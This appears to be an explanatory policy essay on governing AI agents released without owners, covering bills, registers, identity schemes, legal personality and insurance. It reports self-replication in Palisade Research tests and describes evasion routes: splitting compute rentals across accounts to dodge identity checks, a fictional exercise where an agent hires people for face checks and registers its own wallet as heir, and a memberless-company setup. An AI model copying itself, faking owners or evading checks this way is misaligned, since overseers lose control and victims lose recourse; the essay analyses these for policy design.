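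The AI researcher David Krueger, who sees Moltbook as a warning sign, thinks it will be difficult to stop people from handing control to agents. He argues instead for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and development before agents become self-sufficient.

It's too late for such limits to prevent ordinary fraud, because people have already downloaded models that are good enough for it. The limits could do more to prevent a catastrophe, because loose agents would stay closer to their present level of ability if there were no stronger models to download. But one country that kept publishing stronger models could supply them to agents everywhere.

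At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. It is too late to keep all AI systems from having this ability, because a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download copied itself in Palisade Research's tests. A government could still forbid people to run an agent that copies itself without approval, but it would have to define approval carefully. The transcription agent's programmer could approve a million copies in advance with one line of instructions, unless the law capped the number or made approvals lapse after a month.

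Authorities would also need to detect violations. Congressman Brad Sherman's bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would fund research into how to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it.

### What the laws and bills would cover

Most of the laws and bills on advanced AI regulate the companies that train models, so they would not apply to a private person in the United States who downloads an open-weight model, builds an agent on it, gives it a wallet and discards the keys.

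The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover systems that people could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years. A statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* also includes systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, in the ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

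Whether this bill covers the releaser depends on how capable her model is, not on whether the agent has an owner. A small model that only transcribes speech would be legal, but a general-purpose model might not be. Reason magazine criticised the bill in a piece titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. If that reading is right, the bill would also cover many people whose agents have owners and do no harm.

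The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft by two House Democrats and one House Republican. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for frontier labs, and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Those powers would do little about a model that people have already downloaded. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final wording, the maker of an open-weight model might have to pay for harm caused by an agent that someone else released.

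Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers someone who downloads a finished model. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which would take a single A100, the processor that ran Palisade's small models, about 10,000 years at full speed. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers with revenue above that figure. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

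| Law or proposal | Who it covers | Does it reach the private releaser? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone who develops or deploys a sufficiently capable system | Yes, if her model is capable enough |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier labs | Apparently not, though it might reach the model's developer |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of very large models | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of such models | No |

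A state could fill this gap with a short law making it an offence to deploy an agent that can pay for its own computing unless the deployer keeps a way to stop it. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws.

### Ball's argument for registration

Dean Ball argues against a total ban in "On the loose", his September 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. His argument has four premises:

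1. Self-sovereign agents will exist whatever governments do.
2. A total ban would shut honest agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime.
3. People can tell honest agents from criminal ones only if each has a lasting, traceable identity.
4. An agent that can lose its customers and money has a reason to behave.

He concludes that lawful agents should be allowed to register and trade, while authorities blacklist criminal ones and freeze their assets.

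Ball thinks such agents are inevitable because some of the abilities they need also make AI useful to businesses, others come with greater intelligence, and nobody can make every AI company in the world align its models. That is plausible, but it's a weak argument against a ban. Laws against burglary are worth having if they make it rarer, even though burglary is inevitable too. If a ban led hosting firms to remove more than 10% of the transcription agent's copies a day, instead of 8%, the family in the earlier example would shrink, even if people kept releasing a few new agents.

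Ball supports the second premise by comparing a total ban to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade worse. The comparison is only partly convincing, because drug users turn to criminals when nobody else will sell to them, whereas someone who needs a transcript can use an agent that has an owner. A banned agent that can only transcribe would probably go broke. But if many ownerless agents were already running, a ban would first cut off the income of those doing honest work, and the ones that could live by crime would survive. The premise is therefore stronger for a large population of agents than for a small one.

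The fourth premise holds only if losing a good reputation is expensive. Suppose the transcription agent makes $75 a day and could cheat a customer out of $500. If authorities catch it, they blacklist it, and it loses ten days' income, or $750, while it sets up under a new identity. If they catch one fraud in four, the average loss is about $188, so cheating is profitable. If the agent also forfeits a $2,000 deposit when caught, the average loss rises to about $688, and cheating is no longer profitable. A register without a deposit may therefore do little to discourage fraud. Even a deposit works only if agents weigh such losses or if cheats go bankrupt faster than honest agents.

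Ball would still keep registered agents out of parts of the economy. He would not let them buy houses, for example, and he suggests that only agents connected to a responsible person should operate construction equipment.

### Identifying a person, a model or a copy

Ball wants any agent that acts for someone to be traceable to that person, often as a legal requirement. For agents that act for nobody, he suggests an identifier for either the model or the individual copy.

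| The identifier names | What it is good for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A victim has somebody to sue | The person has died, or took money to lend a name |
| A model | Businesses can refuse a model with a bad record | An agent can misreport which model it runs |
| A single copy | Each agent has its own record | A blacklisted agent can start a new copy and send it the money |

Authorities could use model identifiers to blacklist every self-sovereign agent built on a model once enough of those agents had committed crimes. Ball thinks blacklisting would give the AI agents that do research at AI companies a reason to align their successors well. It would also punish honest agents, because agents built on the same model can have very different instructions and tools, and an open-weight model may have thousands of users who have never met. The certificate from a trusted execution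 environment could at least prove which model an agent runs.

Identifying copies is fairer, but copying makes it unclear what an identifier refers to. Hu and Rong cite research by Douglas and co-authors, who found that AI systems behave differently depending on whether they identify with the running copy, the model or a persona. One practical answer is to register families of agents. Each new copy would name its parent, and blacklisting an agent would also blacklist its descendants. An agent could lie about its parent, but a payment from the parent's wallet might expose the lie.

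Companies that sell computing could also check their customers' identities, as banks do. Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech but thinks nobody should be able to open an anonymous cloud account with access to large-scale computing. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers.

It is hard to decide how much computing counts as "large". Suppose providers check any account that rents 50 or more processors. A family of 10,000 agents, each with its own processor, could avoid the check by renting 49 at a time through 205 accounts. A threshold of one processor would cover all of these accounts, but also every student who rents a processor for an afternoon. As a compromise, providers could check small customers only when several accounts install the same software or pay from related wallets.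 None of these checks would affect agents that run on hijacked machines.

### A design from China

An agent can have a traceable owner without revealing that owner to everyone it deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national system in China that was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. It splits the information between two government agencies. The transcription agent's programmer would use it like this:

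1. She proves who she is once, with a face check, to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends the State Information Center a reference number and confirms that she is real, without giving her name.
2. She installs a connector beside her agent and registers the agent's public key with the Center. The Center issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person.
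3. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service checks and keeps the proof but doesn't learn her name.
4. If the agent cheats a customer, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

Neither agency can identify her alone, so a thief who stole one agency's records would get only half the link. The Center can also revoke the agent's credential, and services that require proof would then refuse its next call. But the cheated customer can't identify her without going to the authorities.

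He and colleagues work for the company and public bodies behind the system, and they are frank about its weaknesses. Both agencies belong to the same state, and nothing technical prevents that state from ordering them, without good reason, to cooperate. The agencies keep separate logs, so no single overseer can follow a whole trace. The authorities don't have to tell a person that they have identified her. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic scheme in which several parties must jointly unlock an identity would resist abuse better, but they argue that it would be harder to run and that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway.

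The main limitation here is that the system traces every credential to a person or an organisation and has no category for an agent without an owner. If the programmer died, a trace would still identify her as the owner, and her agent could keep presenting valid proofs until the credential expired or somebody revoked it.

### How agents and people could get around a register

Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary, and some agents would never register. He and colleagues expect the pressure to register to depend on how many services demand proof of registration. If freelance sites, cloud firms and payment companies all required it, an unregistered transcription agent would have trouble finding work, but an agent that steals computing and sells stolen data would hardly be affected. Registration is therefore more useful for excluding unregistered agents from the lawful economy than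 for finding agents that already operate outside it.

A false owner is harder to deal with. He and his colleagues expect a black market in verified people, as there has been wherever governments required real names. Because their system checks a person only once, one recruit can register any number of agents. If a recruit costs $100 and registers 1,000 agents, that is ten cents per agent. A limit of ten agents per person would raise the cost to $10 per agent, and a yearly face check would raise it further. Neither measure would stop someone with plenty of money, but both would make a large swarm easier to notice.

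Hu and Fangting design an imaginary rule that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and an heir, playing the rule's designers and its attackers in turn. In the last round, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass face checks for it, and registers its own wallet as its human heir. When its real owner dies, the agent "inherits itself". The documents are all in order, but nobody can meet the new owner. The earlier rounds raise a worse problem, which is that somebody may have a reason to kill an owner if the agent then passes automatically to an heir. This is fiction, and no agent has done it, but a register does create a reason to fake the people listed on it.

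Registration also threatens the anonymity of people who have done nothing wrong. Ball suggests that a website could confirm that an account holder is human without learning who they are. The Chinese design, by He and colleagues, similarly hides the owner from businesses. They think such a system is justified only where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and courts can restrain the authorities. They advise against deploying it where courts can't, and they leave open whether China meets these conditions.

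The European Union's digital identity wallet lets users decide what to reveal, which protects them from the state. But an agent's owner can choose to reveal nothing, so the wallet wouldn't help a victim much. He et al. expect countries to disagree about whose tracing requests to honour, which could split the market for agents into blocs. An agent could then look for the country with the weakest checks.

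### Giving an agent legal personality

Legal personality means that the law treats something as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, as it does with companies. Qu and colleagues consider a limited version for self-sovereign agents because a court that wants to compensate a victim needs a defendant that can hold money and have duties. The agent might have to carry insurance or deposit a bond, but it wouldn't get human rights.

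The hobbyist lost $8,000 worth of family films to the dead programmer's transcription agent. The agent had $27,000 in its wallet, but only the agent had the key. If the law had required it to leave a $10,000 bond with an outside firm before it could trade, a court could have paid him from the bond.

An agent may be able to get something close to this already. In 2014, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how someone could give an agent control of an American limited liability company:

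1. She founds the company as its only member.
2. She signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever the agent decides, and transfers the agent's wallet and accounts to it.
3. She resigns, leaving a company with no members and an agreement that still applies.

Many states dissolve a company that goes too long without members, but Bayern argued that the founding agreement can sometimes override this rule. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept his reading.

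Lynn LoPucki treats Bayern's idea as a warning in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). A company would give an agent a respectable identity, under which it could collect money and hide that no human was in charge. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish helps most. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration easily, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to be strict.

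*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-tier register for agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. To encourage sign-up, standard registration gives it a defined legal status with some protections, including limited liability. Full registration requires a bond, held by a program on a blockchain, and a contract, readable by both people and software, that specifies how to resolve disputes. Werbach expects the records to give insurers the information they need to price insurance for agents, so that the system could sustain itself without government mandates.

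Suppose the transcription agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $8,000 of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $2 million. Its expected damage is $400 + $2,000 = $2,400 a year. It earns about $27,000 a year after costs, so it could afford an insurance premium somewhat above $2,400. A $10,000 bond would cover the smaller loss in full but only 0.5% of the larger one, so a bond can't replace insurance.

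These losses may not be independent, which is a problem for the insurer. If 1,000 agents share a model and one flaw leads 100 of them to cause the larger loss, the insurer owes $200 million, compared with expected claims of $2.4 million a year. It would probably refuse to cover such risks or insist on a way to stop the agents, and a way to stop them would restore some of the supervision their releasers gave up.

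### Who hides behind the agent

Qu and colleagues warn that legal personality could shield the people behind an agent from liability. A releaser might put a risky agent in a company with $500, take the profits it makes, and leave anyone it harms with only the $500 to share. The rule at the end of the previous section would have required her to compensate them herself.

Their remedy would attach legal duties to the agent's assets, so that courts could freeze or seize those assets, and would keep people liable if they materially enable or profit from the agent. Attaching duties to assets works only if courts can reach them, and they can't reach bitcoin in a sealed wallet. Keeping people liable conflicts with Werbach's use of limited liability to encourage registration, since a releaser who stays fully liable gains less by registering. One compromise would limit her liability only while the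 agent has enough insurance. Werbach's own safeguard is to let courts look past the agent to the people behind it, which doesn't help if nobody can find them.

Hu and Rong discuss a different proposal by Arbel and co-authors, for an "Algorithmic Corporation" that AI systems operate and people own. This gives a victim a human owner to pursue. Hu and Rong object that the owners might not be able to stop the agents and could be blamed for a system they don't control. That objection is serious for someone who inherits shares in such a company, but much weaker for people who chose to buy a share of an agent that nobody can stop.

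Pope Leo XIV objects to legal personhood for AI in general. On 30 October 2026, he told a group of AI scientists that granting it risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). That risk remains even if the statute keeps people liable, because a court or a newspaper may blame the agent and stop looking for whoever released it. But when a search has already failed, refusing to recognise the agent won't help find the releaser, and it may leave money in the agent's wallet that could have gone to a victim.

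Courts may be able to reach that money without treating the agent as a legal person. In many countries, someone whose boat was hit can sue the ship that hit it, and a court can seize and sell the ship even if its owner never turns up. A similar claim against an agent's assets would pay victims without letting the agent sign contracts or start companies. It would also address much of the Pope's concern and most of LoPucki's.

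### Which policies can be combined

A ban on releases, a register and claims against an agent's assets can operate together. A government could make it an offence to give up the means of stopping an agent, and require agents with owners to show a credential when they rent a lot of computing power. Some agents would still lose their owners without anyone committing an offence, because an owner died or forgot a password. A court could appoint an administrator for these agents, as it does for a bankrupt company, to collect the money, pay any claims and shut the agent down or find it a new owner. Hu and Fangting suggest, by analogy with wild animals, that whoever recaptures an ownerless agent might become its owner, which would give people a reason to look for one.

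A ban conflicts with Ball's open register and with full legal personality. If an ownerless agent could register and trade indefinitely, anyone could release one legally by registering it first. A government has to choose between these policies, and the choice depends mostly on how many such agents exist. While there are few, little would be lost by banning their release, because agents with owners can do the same legitimate work. If hundreds of thousands were already working and hosting firms in several countries refused to remove them, Ball would have the better argument. Qu and colleagues knew of no complete example in April 2026, so a ban looks like the better policy for now.

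Registration would be more attractive if agents behaved better when they had something to lose. A freelance site could test this by requiring deposits from some agents and comparing complaints about them with complaints about the others. Legal personality would make more sense if agents usually held enough money or insurance to pay for the damage they did, and if insurers would cover agents that nobody can stop. If insurers refuse to cover such agents at any price the agents could afford, that is a good reason not to let them trade.
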